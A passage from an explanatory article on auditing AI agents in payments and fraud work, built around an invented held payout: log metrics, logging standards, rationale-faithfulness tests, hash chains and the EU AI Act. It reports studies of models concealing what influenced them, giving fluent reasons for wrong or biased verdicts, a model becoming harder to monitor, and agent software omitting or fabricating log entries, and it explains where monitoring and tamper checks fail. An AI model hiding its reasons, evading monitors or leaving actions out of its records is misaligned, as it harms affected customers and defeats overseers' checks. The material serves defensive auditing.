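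Their proposition on policy checkability is that a policy is undecidable from a log if even one field needed to decide whether an action complied is missing from every entry that could have supplied it. The proof takes one step, because the decision requires all of the needed fields. They say that this is not a deep result. But a firm that leaves one necessary field out of its log format may be unable to check any hold under F-12, however many events it logs.

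If no system stores the device list when the decision is made, nobody can recover it later, even with Nian and colleagues' method for working out which agent wrote which passage of a text after the logs are gone.

The proposition is slightly too strong for rules with several conditions. If the agent had held a payout of €800 under F-12, the amount alone would prove the violation, without the device count. A field is therefore essential only when the other fields don't settle whether there was a violation, as with the seller's €1,840.

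### Measuring a small log

The paper also defines measures for each dimension. Three of them are easy to compute by hand:

- Coverage is the number of relevant steps that appear in the log, divided by the number of relevant steps that took place.
- Fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields that the log contains, taken over the steps that appear in it.
- Decidability is the number of policies that the log can settle, divided by the number of policies to be checked.

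A hypothetical, poorer log of the same payout omits failed calls, so it contains five of the six tool calls and its coverage is 5/6, or 0.83. Each entry needs a tool name, arguments, a result and a time. Four entries have all of these, but the device query scores 0.75 because its entry has "ok" instead of the list as the result. Fidelity is the average across the five entries, (1 + 0.75 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.95.

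The marketplace wants to check four policies against this log:

| Policy | What the check needs | Can the log settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up the account before any hold | Both calls and their times | Yes |
| The rule engine orders a hold before the agent places it | The engine's result and both times | Yes |
| F-12: at least three new devices | The list of devices | No |
| The agent repeats a failed hold at most once | Every failed attempt | No |

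Decidability is 2/4, or 0.50. With a fidelity of 0.95, the log looks nearly complete, yet it is useless for the seller's complaint. If the marketplace adds the device list, fidelity rises by only 0.05, to 1.00, but decidability rises by 0.25, to 0.75. Adding a thousand entries about page views would not change any of the three figures.

These results depend on which fields someone decides are necessary. If the marketplace decides that F-12 needs only the count, the log is enough to settle F-12, and the hold is judged compliant. The marketplace would then get a better score for a shallower check. The paper defines a system as auditable when its measures reach thresholds that each firm sets for itself, but it gives no guidance on where to set them. For enforcement actions that harm someone, it seems safer to ignore the average and require the log to contain the raw facts needed to settle every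 rule the action depended on.

### What recording costs in time

Nian and colleagues measured their median delay of 8.3 milliseconds on Aegis, their program that intercepts each tool call before it runs. Aegis extracts the text from the call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk, applies the policies, and then allows the call, blocks it or passes it to a person. Of the 1,000 consecutive calls they timed, 5% took longer than 14.7 milliseconds and 1% took longer than 23.1 milliseconds.

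The paper does not specify the hardware. It presents the 8.3 milliseconds as the overhead of checking calls with tamper-evident records, but its breakdown lists only extraction, a network round trip, classification and policy evaluation, not signing or storing the record. Other measurements suggest that signing and storage add little time. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) reports a median of 6.34 milliseconds for writing an audit entry to a working product's database, though from only 20 writes. Writes to memory in a test version took 39 to 56 microseconds, less than a hundredth of that time, so most of the 6.34 milliseconds probably comes from using storage that survives a restart.

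At that median, the six calls behind the seller's hold would add about 50 milliseconds in total.

Besides adding delay, the checking can raise false alarms. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set, but it also raised false alarms on six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). At a payments company, a wrongly stopped call could mean that a customer's money does not arrive. Software that only records calls avoids this risk.

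### Six open-source projects and 617 findings

To show that today's agents are poorly prepared for audits, Nian and colleagues scanned the code of six well-known open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. Their scanner, Agent Audit, reads code without running it. It reported 617 security findings, rating 269 of them critical and placing 134 of them in its highest confidence tier. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept whatever the model sends without checking it.

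These findings are about security, and the scan did not measure whether the projects record arguments, approvals or retries. The paper argues that a project with basic security gaps is unlikely to meet the harder requirements of an audit. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because a tool that accepts a dangerous command can still log it exactly, unless the command alters the log.

The 617 findings may also not all be defects. When the team ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it produced 680 raw findings and automatically classed 615 of them as likely false positives. Only 31 were confirmed. Many of the dismissed findings reflected OpenClaw's deliberate trust in its extensions, so the proportions may differ for the six projects. All six are also open projects, several of them research code, so the scan is weak evidence about a bank's private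 systems. A more direct survey would run the agents and try to answer an auditor's questions from their logs.

### Current logging formats

A firm can start from an existing format, though none covers everything in the seller's record. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log for AI agents. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and this one has no official standing. The March version expired on 29 September 2026.

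The draft requires eleven fields in each entry, including the agent's identity and version, the time, the type of action and its outcome. It has separate entry types for delegation, escalation and errors, and it allows "denied" as an outcome, so blocked attempts can be recorded. But the model's name and the rule applied are both optional. The sample entry for a £500 transfer cites "payment-policy-v3.2", which identifies a whole policy rather than the rule that decided the case.

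The larger problem for the seller is that the draft forbids raw inputs in the log, to protect personal data. The log instead stores a hash, a short code computed from a tool's arguments and results. A reviewer can use the hash to confirm that a device list is the original, but not to recover the list. Firms that need the raw data must keep it in a separate system, linked by the entry's number. If the marketplace used this format without building that system, a reviewer couldn't decide the seller's objection.

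AIMS, short for AI Identity Management System, has more standing because an IETF working group has adopted it. It grew out of *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by staff of companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. It is still a work in progress and is not binding. It mainly covers how an agent proves its identity and permissions, so its minimum audit fields include the agent's identity, the person it acts for, the tool, the action requested and whether the system authorised it.

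Zhao points out that those minimum fields do not include the action's arguments. An entry could therefore show that payout-agent requested and received permission to hold a payout, without showing which payout or how much. AIMS also leaves the policy to each firm, so the firm has to add rule names and versions. *WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (2026), another individual draft, would help by adding a signed record tied to the exact bytes of the authorised request, but a reviewer would still need the request itself.

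OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how programs report what they are doing, mainly so that engineers can find faults. It defines a field for the parameters passed to a tool call, which the AIMS minimum lacks, and fields for the call's identifier and the model's instructions. Its conventions for calls to generative models have the status "Development", so field names may change. The software company TinyFish, in *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, argues that the conventions identify which software ran but not who authorised it or under what constraints. The marketplace could use OpenTelemetry for its tool calls and AIMS for identity and permission, but would have to add the rules, their versions and the raw facts itself.

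Official standards may soon help. Zhao reports that an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final-draft stage in August 2026 and that a European one is awaiting approval. The EU's AI Act already requires that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically, but it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular dispute. The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 at the earliest, not from August 2026 as Sharif's draft assumes.

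### Choosing fields from the questions

The entries themselves take little storage. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 records a day, enough for about 1,600 payouts at six records each, needs 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year. But his format contains hashes in place of raw data. Full conversations, documents and device histories take more space, and they expose more of people's private lives if they leak. Because of that privacy risk, recording everything would be a poor policy even if storage were free.

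A firm can choose which fields to record by working from the disputes it expects. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when four things are fixed before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. In the seller's case, the claim might be that at least three devices new to her account used it in the 24 hours before the hold, as F-12 version 7 requires. The device service supplies the device keys and times of use, and the account service supplies the history. The hold was wrong if fewer than three of the keys are new to the account.

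The marketplace can then test each field by imagining the record without it. If the remaining fields would fit two histories that lead to different verdicts, the marketplace has to keep the field. A reviewer needs the times of use, for instance, to tell whether K-301 fell inside the 24 hours. The verdict on F-12 would be the same without the devices' locations, so this claim gives no reason to keep them. The marketplace can also leave out the agent's own confidence score, unless some rule depends on it.

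The finished format is worth checking against the questions again, because fields get lost between the plan and the code. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) derives an agent's logging from stated goals and lists tool-call parameters among the things to record. Its sample code stores the time, session, function name and phase of a call, but not its parameters.

This method covers only the questions someone thought of in advance. A regulator might later ask whether F-12 holds payouts more often for sellers who travel, and a marketplace that had discarded all location data could not answer. For actions that are hard to undo, a firm should keep somewhat more than its known questions require. It could also keep fuller records for a small random sample of decisions, so that it can estimate answers to new questions without storing full records on everyone.

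## Checking that the recorded reason is the real one

Suppose the record of the invented payout also has a field for the agent's own explanation, and the agent wrote "Payout held because of unusual account behaviour." The hold actually came from F-12 and a count of three new devices. A busy reviewer might accept the agent's explanation because it reads well, and would then have no reason to open the device list, where the mistake is.

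A rationale is faithful if it names the factors that in fact produced the decision. An agent can write an unfaithful one without any intent to deceive. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the relation between a decision and its explanation as

Y = f(X, U_Y)

Z = g(X, Y, U_Z)

where X is the prompt, Y the decision and Z the explanation. Each U stands for influences that nobody outside the model can see, such as tendencies it acquired in training. The decision is itself an input to the explanation, so a model can arrive at a hold for one reason and then write a different reason that suits a hold.

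### Rules, attributions and rationales

A record can contain three kinds of reason, which belong in separate fields because each needs its own check. The first is the rule that applied, here F-12 version 7. If a rule engine made the decision, replaying the decision confirms which rule applied. The second is an attribution, a calculation of how much each input contributed to a score. The third is the agent's rationale, which is not based on a calculation.

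The most common method of attribution is SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations). It uses a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose the invented marketplace had used its scoring model instead of F-12, with three inputs: the number of new devices, the amount and the hour of the login. The average score across past payouts is 0.10 and this payout scores 0.91, so SHAP has to divide a difference of 0.81 among the inputs. It fixes some inputs at the seller's values, lets the others vary as they do in past payouts, and averages the resulting scores:

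| Inputs fixed at the seller's values | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Devices | 0.50 |
| Amount | 0.20 |
| Hour | 0.16 |
| Devices and amount | 0.75 |
| Devices and hour | 0.61 |
| Amount and hour | 0.25 |
| All three | 0.91 |

The amount that the devices add depends on what is already fixed. They add 0.40 if they come first, 0.55 after the amount alone, 0.45 after the hour alone, and 0.66 if they come last. Three inputs can be fixed in six orders. The devices come first in two of them and last in two, so their SHAP value is

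(2 × 0.40 + 0.55 + 0.45 + 2 × 0.66) / 6 = 0.52.

The same calculation gives 0.19 for the amount and 0.10 for the hour, and the three values add up to 0.81.

These values measure how far each input moved the score, not whether it changed the outcome. The hour has the smallest value, but if the hour varies, the score averages 0.75, below the 0.85 threshold for a hold. A reviewer therefore needs the threshold as well as the SHAP values. SHAP also doesn't check whether the inputs are correct, so it would assign 0.52 to "three new devices" even though one of them was an old laptop.

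TreeSHAP, an exact version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, is fast. Language models take much more computation to analyse. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) needed about 440 model calls to explain one loan with 21 inputs. They asked four small open models whether each input would raise a prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, and compared the answers with the models' SHAP values. When the models also had to explain their answers, the answers matched the SHAP values for between 29.4 and 57.2% of the inputs on average, and guessing would match about a third. The models were weak predictors, and the question concerned an input's effect on the task in general, so a wrong answer is not quite a false account of the model's own decision. The researchers suspect that the models judged inputs by their names, such as "profit", and suggest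 replacing the names with neutral labels.

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), a related study of loan defaults, treats a model's explanations as unverified claims to be checked against SHAP. A fraud team would benefit from treating an agent's rationale the same way.

### Coherent reasons for wrong verdicts

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, a preprint by a single author, tested whether an investigation agent makes better decisions than the fraud classifier it relies on. It used PaySim, a synthetic dataset of 6.4 million mobile-money transactions. The classifier gave each transaction a fraud score. The agent, which ran on Llama 3.3 70B, received only the uncertain cases, with scores between 0.2 and 0.8. In at most eight rounds, it could call four tools, which returned the transaction's details, the classifier's score with its five largest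 SHAP values, the accounts' links to other accounts, and the distance to known fraudulent and legitimate cases. The agent had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate" and give a written rationale.

On 60 cases, half of them fraudulent, the agent was right in 39 (65.0%). Treating every classifier score of 0.5 or more as fraud was right in 43 (71.7%). The two methods disagreed in eight cases, in which the agent corrected two of the classifier's errors and introduced six new ones. It gave a coherent rationale for each new error.

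The sample is too small to show that the agent is worse, since eight coin tosses split six to two or more unevenly about 29% of the time. The study also covers only one run of one model. But the agent gave coherent rationales for six new errors, which shows that a well-argued verdict can be wrong. A reviewer who read only the rationales would probably have approved all six.

In one case, a withdrawal of 411,566.70 had a classifier score of 0.677, and its two largest SHAP values both pointed towards fraud. In its rationale, the agent called the score "the strongest piece of evidence" but concluded "not fraud", because the nearest legitimate example was closer than the nearest fraudulent one. The transaction was fraudulent. The agent's description of the score echoes its instructions, which told it to treat the classifier's output as the strongest signal, but its verdict went against them.

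The part of the agent's rationale about distances may well be faithful. In all eight disagreements, the agent overrode a score above 0.5 and cited the same comparison. A faithful rationale for a bad decision is useful because it shows the firm what to fix. But the study did not change the distances to see whether the verdicts would change too, so the evidence for this explanation comes from the agent's own words.

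### How often models disclose an influence

Researchers can test whether a model discloses what influenced its answer by planting a hint. The model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint influenced it, and the researchers check whether it acknowledges the hint in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

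In *Lie to Me*, which also reports those two figures, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher this time, at 74.8%, which Young attributes partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rates also depended on the grading method. One method counted 69.7% of the 10,276 influenced answers as faithful, and another counted 82.6% of the same answers. A vendor's claim that its model is "80% faithful" therefore means little unless the vendor also describes the test and the grading method.

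The models were least open, at 35.5%, when the hint was a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. This could matter for fraud teams, whose agents often see the outcomes of previous alerts on an account. An agent might follow an old verdict but mention only the new transactions in its rationale.

If the marketplace has access to the chain of thought, it should also store it with the rationale, because the final answer may omit an influence that the chain of thought mentions. By a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same questions and models, reports that the two texts diverged in 55.4% of the cases where the hint influenced the answer.

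The chain of thought may become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it has more control over its chain of thought, which contains less incriminating information. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. Astra also broke safety restrictions less often overall. Still, OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

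### Required citations and changed facts

One such method is to make the agent cite its evidence, and then to change that evidence. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, used this in a system that dismisses, monitors or escalates money-laundering alerts. Every policy passage, customer detail and set of transactions has an identifier. The model must cite at least one item in each paragraph of its rationale, and list separately any evidence that is missing or contradicts its conclusion. If a citation refers to an item that does not exist, or an amount or date does not match the evidence, a program rejects it and the model tries again.

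A model can cite a real document that had no effect on its decision, which Torres and colleagues call a decorative citation. To detect these, their system removes or replaces a cited item and runs the case again. It also looks for small, plausible changes to the facts that should reverse the decision, such as removing a link to a high-risk account. The paper compares the full system with two simpler versions:

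| Measure | Model alone | With retrieved evidence | With changed-fact tests as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation validity | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Evidence support | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Counterfactual faithfulness | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

Citation validity is the share of cited items that exist. Evidence support is the share of sentences in the rationale whose names and numbers appear in the evidence they cite. Counterfactual faithfulness measures whether the model stops citing an important item and adjusts its rationale or decision as expected when that item is removed. Only this last measure tests whether the evidence mattered. The middle version scored 0.57 on it despite nearly perfect citations, and even the full system scored only 0.76.

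All these scores come from synthetic data. The alerts and transactions came from a statistical model of one bank's data and from a simulator, and the team built the collection of policy documents itself. The paper does not name the language models. The full system has an advantage on citation validity because it rejects invalid citations before scoring. The results make the checks worth trying, but a bank cannot assume it would get the same scores.

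### Testing the reason for the held payout

The marketplace can combine these ideas in four steps. First, it can have the agent record its reason before acting. The payment tool could refuse to place a hold until the agent has filled in a form with the rule, its version and the identifiers of the facts it relies on. For this payout, the form would contain F-12 version 7, the amount of €1,840 and the three device keys. It would have no field for a vague reason such as "unusual account behaviour". This prevents the agent from tailoring its reason to a hold already in place, although the model may still have decided on the hold before filling in the form. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking a model for an explanation can change its decision, so any later test should use the same form as the live system.

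Next, a program checks that every cited item exists and supports the claim. It looks up F-12 version 7 in the rule register, finds the three keys in the device query result, and confirms that all three times fall within the 24 hours and that the payout is above €1,000. The agent's original sentence fails this check because it contains nothing to look up.

Third, the marketplace changes a cited fact and checks whether the decision changes. This applies the removal test for decisive rules to facts. The test has to run on a copy of the case that cannot move real money, and the facts in the copy have to stay consistent. For example, a tester who reduces the count from three to two also has to give the laptop a fingerprint that the device service recognises, or the list and the count will not match.

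A rule engine made this decision, so a single replay is enough. With two new devices, F-12 does not fire and the payout goes out. To check what "unusual account behaviour" might have meant, the tester can also raise the seller's average payout from €760 to €1,000. F-20, the rule on unusually large payouts, then no longer flags the account, but the hold stays in place. The marketplace could avoid vague wording by having software write the reason from the engine's result and storing the agent's own prose in a separate field marked unverified.

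An agent that reads F-12 as prose and decides for itself needs repeated runs, because its answers can change for no good reason. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that removing a comma can be enough. The marketplace might get these invented results:

| Change to the copied case | Holds in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 19 |
| Two new devices instead of three | 2 |
| Average payout of €1,000 instead of €760 | 19 |
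| A different first name for the seller | 18 |

The unchanged case is the control. The drop from 19 to 2 is far larger than the agent's ordinary variation, but the drop from 19 to 18 is not.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested whether the clinical concepts that models cite affect their answers. They gave six models 150 medical exam questions, removed each concept a model had cited, and asked again. In one question about a newborn, removing the heart defect changed the answer, but removing the mother's substance use did not. Only 23.3% of all the cited concepts changed the answer. The rate was lower for correct answers than for wrong ones (21.2% against 39.8%), and lower for models that gave the same answer every time. Bolla and colleagues suspect that models use shortcuts on questions they find easy. But a model whose answers vary between runs may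 also change its answer after a removal that had no effect, and the rate counts every change. Some of the higher rate for wrong answers could therefore be noise.

An unchanged decision is also ambiguous, because the cited fact may not have affected it, or the other facts may have been enough without it. For example, F-12 and F-31 might each justify a hold. To tell these cases apart, the tester should change the cited facts together as well as one at a time.

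### Facts the agent did not cite

The fourth step is to change an uncited fact that should not matter, such as the seller's first name. If the decision changes, the rationale has left something out. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues ran this test on seven models that made hiring, loan and university admission decisions (*Biases in the Blind Spot*, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its reasoning never cited religion. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the rejection and as outweighed by good credit in the approval.

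Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of responses where the decision flipped. A person reading the rationales one at a time would have found each reasonable.

An effect of that size is too small to find in one seller's case. In 100 payouts, it would mean about four more holds or releases, which the agent's ordinary variation could hide. The marketplace needs to run this test on a large batch of past payouts and compare how often the decision flips in each direction. It also needs to check the altered cases for unintended differences, because a new name can suggest more than one thing about a person. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of their candidate concepts because the altered texts might have differed in other ways.

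Testers also have to think of a fact before they can check whether it influenced a decision. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model propose candidate facts from a sample of applications, and found influences that earlier studies of the same kind had not covered, such as formal writing and fluency in Spanish. To test the method, they planted hidden biases in a model, and the method found 85% of them.

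If an agent never needs a fact, a firm can remove that fact's influence instead of testing for it. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) does this by limiting which concepts can influence a model's decision. The marketplace could withhold the seller's name from the agent, though her email address or shop name might still reveal it.

Reruns take time and money, so it makes sense to run the first two steps on every enforcement action and the changed-fact tests only on disputes and a random sample. Torres and colleagues suggest limiting the tests to one or two per alert, and running the full process only on high-risk or ambiguous alerts.

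### A faithful reason for a wrong hold

If the agent had written "F-12 version 7: three new devices in 24 hours", its rationale would have passed all these tests, and the seller's money would still have been held. The tests establish that the hold depended on the device count, but not that the count was right, because the citation check accepts whatever the device service reported.

The tests also cannot tell whether F-12 is a sensible rule, or whether it stops too many honest sellers who update their browsers.

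A finding that a rationale is faithful applies only to the input changes that were tested. Bolla and colleagues call their evidence behavioural because it shows how outputs respond to inputs, not what happens inside the model. An agent that releases the payout at two devices and holds it at three might still behave strangely when a login comes from abroad or the customer writes in another language.

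A pass also applies only to the model, prompt and tools that the marketplace tested. If an agent places a hold in March, the marketplace changes the prompt in April and the seller complains in May, a test with the new prompt is weak evidence about the March hold. The marketplace would need the old prompt and access to the old model, which a vendor may have withdrawn by then. For large or irreversible enforcement actions, running the tests soon after the decision and storing the results with the record is safer.

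## Keeping records complete, unaltered and available

Suppose the seller in the invented case complains on 10 April. An employee who wants the hold of 3 March to look justified opens its decision record and replaces K-118, the key of the seller's old laptop, with the key of a device the seller has never used. The reviewer then finds three new devices and rejects the complaint. The marketplace needs a way to show that nobody has altered the record and that the agent's software recorded everything the agent did.

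### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash, the short code computed from a text, always comes out the same for the same text, and finding a second text with the same hash is practically impossible. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, computes it as

h(n) = SHA-256(h(n − 1), n, contents of entry n)

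where n is the entry's number and SHA-256 is a common method of computing hashes. Here are three entries from the seller's payout, with invented hashes of four characters:

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New devices: K-301, K-302, K-118 | 0000 | 5b20 |
| 2 | F-12 v7: hold | 5b20 | 91ac |
| 3 | Hold placed on P-7719 | 91ac | e6b4 |

If the employee changes K-118 to K-303, the hash of entry 1 changes from 5b20 to c7e1. He can overwrite the stored hash, but entry 2 still contains 5b20 as the previous hash. To hide the edit, he also has to recompute entries 2 and 3. Anyone who can write to the whole log can do that in an instant, producing a valid chain that ends in f493 instead of e6b4.

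A signature exposes edits by an employee who can change the log but cannot use the signing key. The logging system signs each hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The employee cannot sign the hash c7e1, so the edited entry fails the check. But the marketplace owns the key, so an ombudsman would have to trust that nobody there had edited the log and signed the chain again.

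A checkpoint held by an outside party removes the need for that trust. At midnight on 3 March, the marketplace sends that party the number of entries and the latest hash, "3, e6b4". In April, the reviewer recomputes the chain, gets f493 at entry 3, and knows that someone has changed the log. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic designs, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is also a valid chain. If someone deleted entry 3, entries 1 and 2 would still verify, but the count in the checkpoint would show that an entry was missing.

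*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists timestamping services, transparency logs and blockchains as possible places for such checkpoints. It notes that an append-only log run by the same organisation still requires others to trust that organisation. The outside party receives only a number and a hash, so it learns nothing about the seller.

A checkpoint protects only what was in the log when the marketplace sent the checkpoint. If the employee had changed the device key on the afternoon of 3 March, the midnight checkpoint would have matched the false version. Hourly checkpoints would leave him much less time to make such a change undetected.

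### Why a valid chain can be incomplete

Suppose the agent's software places another hold at 13:25 and writes no entry for it. The next entry takes the next number and links to the last entry in the log, so the chain has no gap. Every signature is valid and the midnight checkpoint matches. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a hash-chained recorder for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The recorder protects the events that reach it but does not guarantee that all of them do.

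Zhao proves that stronger protection of the same log cannot close this gap. The proof compares two possible histories. In the marketplace's first history, the agent places two holds in March, both under a rule in force. In the second, it places the same two holds and a third that no rule allows, and its software leaves the third out of the log. Both histories produce the same log, including every hash and signature, so a reviewer who has only this log cannot tell whether every hold in March followed a rule.

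Zhao therefore allows three verdicts on a claim that every action in a given period complied with a policy:

- Contradicted: the records establish that at least one action within the claim violated the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- Supported: the records show that the log captured every action within the claim, and each one complied.
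- Undecidable: the records establish neither. The auditor then names the record that would have settled the question.

If a regulator is told that "every hold follows our rules," one hold that broke the rules is enough to contradict the claim, even if many other entries are missing. Supporting the claim requires ruling out violations that nobody recorded, and the agent's own log cannot do that, even with a thousand compliant entries. The regulator should therefore ask for a record that the agent's team did not write.

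Zhao's proofs depend on the assumption that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its log but never enters one that did not happen. Zhao also assumes that systems outside the audited party's control accurately record what passes through them, and that the audited party cannot alter or forge those records. The proofs further depend on the assumptions that an approval under a person's account came from that person, and that a record described as complete contains every event of its kind in the period.

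Any of these can fail. Software can log a hold that never took effect, and colleagues share passwords. The device service in the invented example miscounted on 3 March, and it would have done so even if another team had run it. A second record helps a reviewer only with the facts it records correctly. Zhao has not yet tested the method on logs with known violations.

### The Hearsay experiment

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of protection on an AI coding agent. They added a hash chain to the log kept by the software that runs the agent, then made that software write false logs. In 14 runs the log omitted a reply from the model, and in 14 others it contained a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, so it did not detect any of the false logs.

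During the same runs, a separate process outside the agent software's control logged the traffic between the software and the model, the programs started and the files changed. Comparing this log with the software's own log flagged all 28. Entries found only in the outside log pointed to omissions, and entries found only in the software's log pointed to fabrications.

This was an easy test because the researchers knew in advance what was false. In a harder test, they set the comparison rules before collecting any logs and checked each log without seeing its original. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for fabrications raised no alarm on the 84 unaltered logs. On an earlier set it caught 109 of 115, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs until the researchers extended their list of harmless differences. Most of those false alarms had one cause, so a firm that starts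 comparing its own logs should probably expect some weeks of tuning.

Reading a log carefully is an unreliable way to detect alterations. In another part of the study, panels of three people read each log and, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the unaltered ones. Of the three language models that tried, one flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the unaltered ones, another flagged 49% and 20%, and the third flagged 85% and 42%.

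Gaps also occur by accident. In 19 of 28 runs, an unmodified version of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, saved logs that omitted some of the model's tool calls. For example, when the model sent several calls at once, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Such logs look complete to a reader. In a payments team's logs, the missing entry could be an attempt to hold or release a payment.

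All the runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates are weak evidence about payments. The failure of the hash chain still applies to payments, because a chain protects only the records the software writes.

### Comparing the hold log with the payment ledger

At the invented marketplace, the payment ledger can serve as the independent record. Another team runs it, every hold on a payout has to pass through it, and the agent and its team cannot alter it. These are the holds of 3 March in both records:

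| Payout | Agent's hold log | Payment ledger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-7719 | €1,840, 09:14:09 | €1,840, 09:14:09 | Match |
| P-7724 | €2,300, 10:02:51 | €2,300, 10:02:51 | Match |
| P-7731 | €1,150, 11:40:17 | No hold | Logged but not placed |
| P-7740 | No entry | €960, 13:25:30 | Placed but not logged |

Each record contains three holds, so comparing the number of holds would not have revealed a discrepancy. The totals differ by €190, but this does not show which holds account for it. The marketplace has to match the holds one by one, using the payout number.

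Checking the log against the ledger shows whether the recorded holds happened. The log records a hold on P-7731, but the payment system never placed one, perhaps because the tool wrongly reported success. If the agent was right to want a hold, a thief may now have €1,150. The ledger shows only one hold on the seller's payout, so the agent's first attempt, which timed out, had no effect.

The marketplace tests whether the log is complete by looking for each ledger entry in it, and finds that the hold on P-7740 is missing. If the ledger shows that the payout agent requested this hold, the claim "the agent logged every hold it placed on 3 March" is contradicted. The claim "every hold it placed on 3 March followed a rule" needs more evidence. F-12 cannot justify the hold, because €960 is below its limit of €1,000. F-31 might, because it holds payouts for 48 hours after a change of bank details.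 If these are the only two rules that hold payouts, and a complete account history shows no such change in the 48 hours before the hold, the second claim is contradicted too. If the account history for that period is lost, the second claim remains undecidable.

If the ledger names only an account that staff and agents share, the marketplace cannot tell who placed the hold. Zhao describes a similar case in which an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. Giving every agent its own account with the payment system lets the marketplace tell who placed the hold.

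If all the holds had matched, that would support the first claim, provided that no hold can bypass the ledger. For instance, an agent that could freeze a whole seller account could stop payouts without placing a hold.

The ledger also doesn't record decisions that move no money, such as refused refunds, so the marketplace would compare the agent's refusals with the refund requests its website received. A bank whose agent clears sanctions alerts can compare the agent's decisions with the screening program's list of alerts. Zhao recommends naming a second source of records for every type of consequential action and routinely comparing the two sets of records. Doing this daily seems sensible because other records that could explain a mismatch may not be kept for long.

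An ombudsman may still object that the marketplace controls both records. Copies held by its bank or by the AI vendor would be stronger evidence. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 calls from one set of runs, and every one matched their outside log byte for byte. A provider's copies would show what the model received and answered, but not whether the payment system carried out a hold.

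### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to systems that it classifies as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text as amended in July 2026. Three articles matter most here:

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system's provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
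| 19 | The system's provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | The deployer, meaning the firm that uses the system | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Six months is the minimum, and the period must suit the system's purpose. Other laws, especially data protection law, can set a different period. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. Under Article 21, an authority can demand access to the provider's logs if it gives reasons.

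Article 12 requires logs for purposes such as spotting risks and monitoring the system in use, but it lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification. A bank could therefore meet it with a log that records every event but not the rule behind a decision.

The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as toys and medical devices. A private firm's system that is already on the market or in use by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Firms often change the models and prompts behind their agents, and the provision does not specify which of those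 changes would count as significant.

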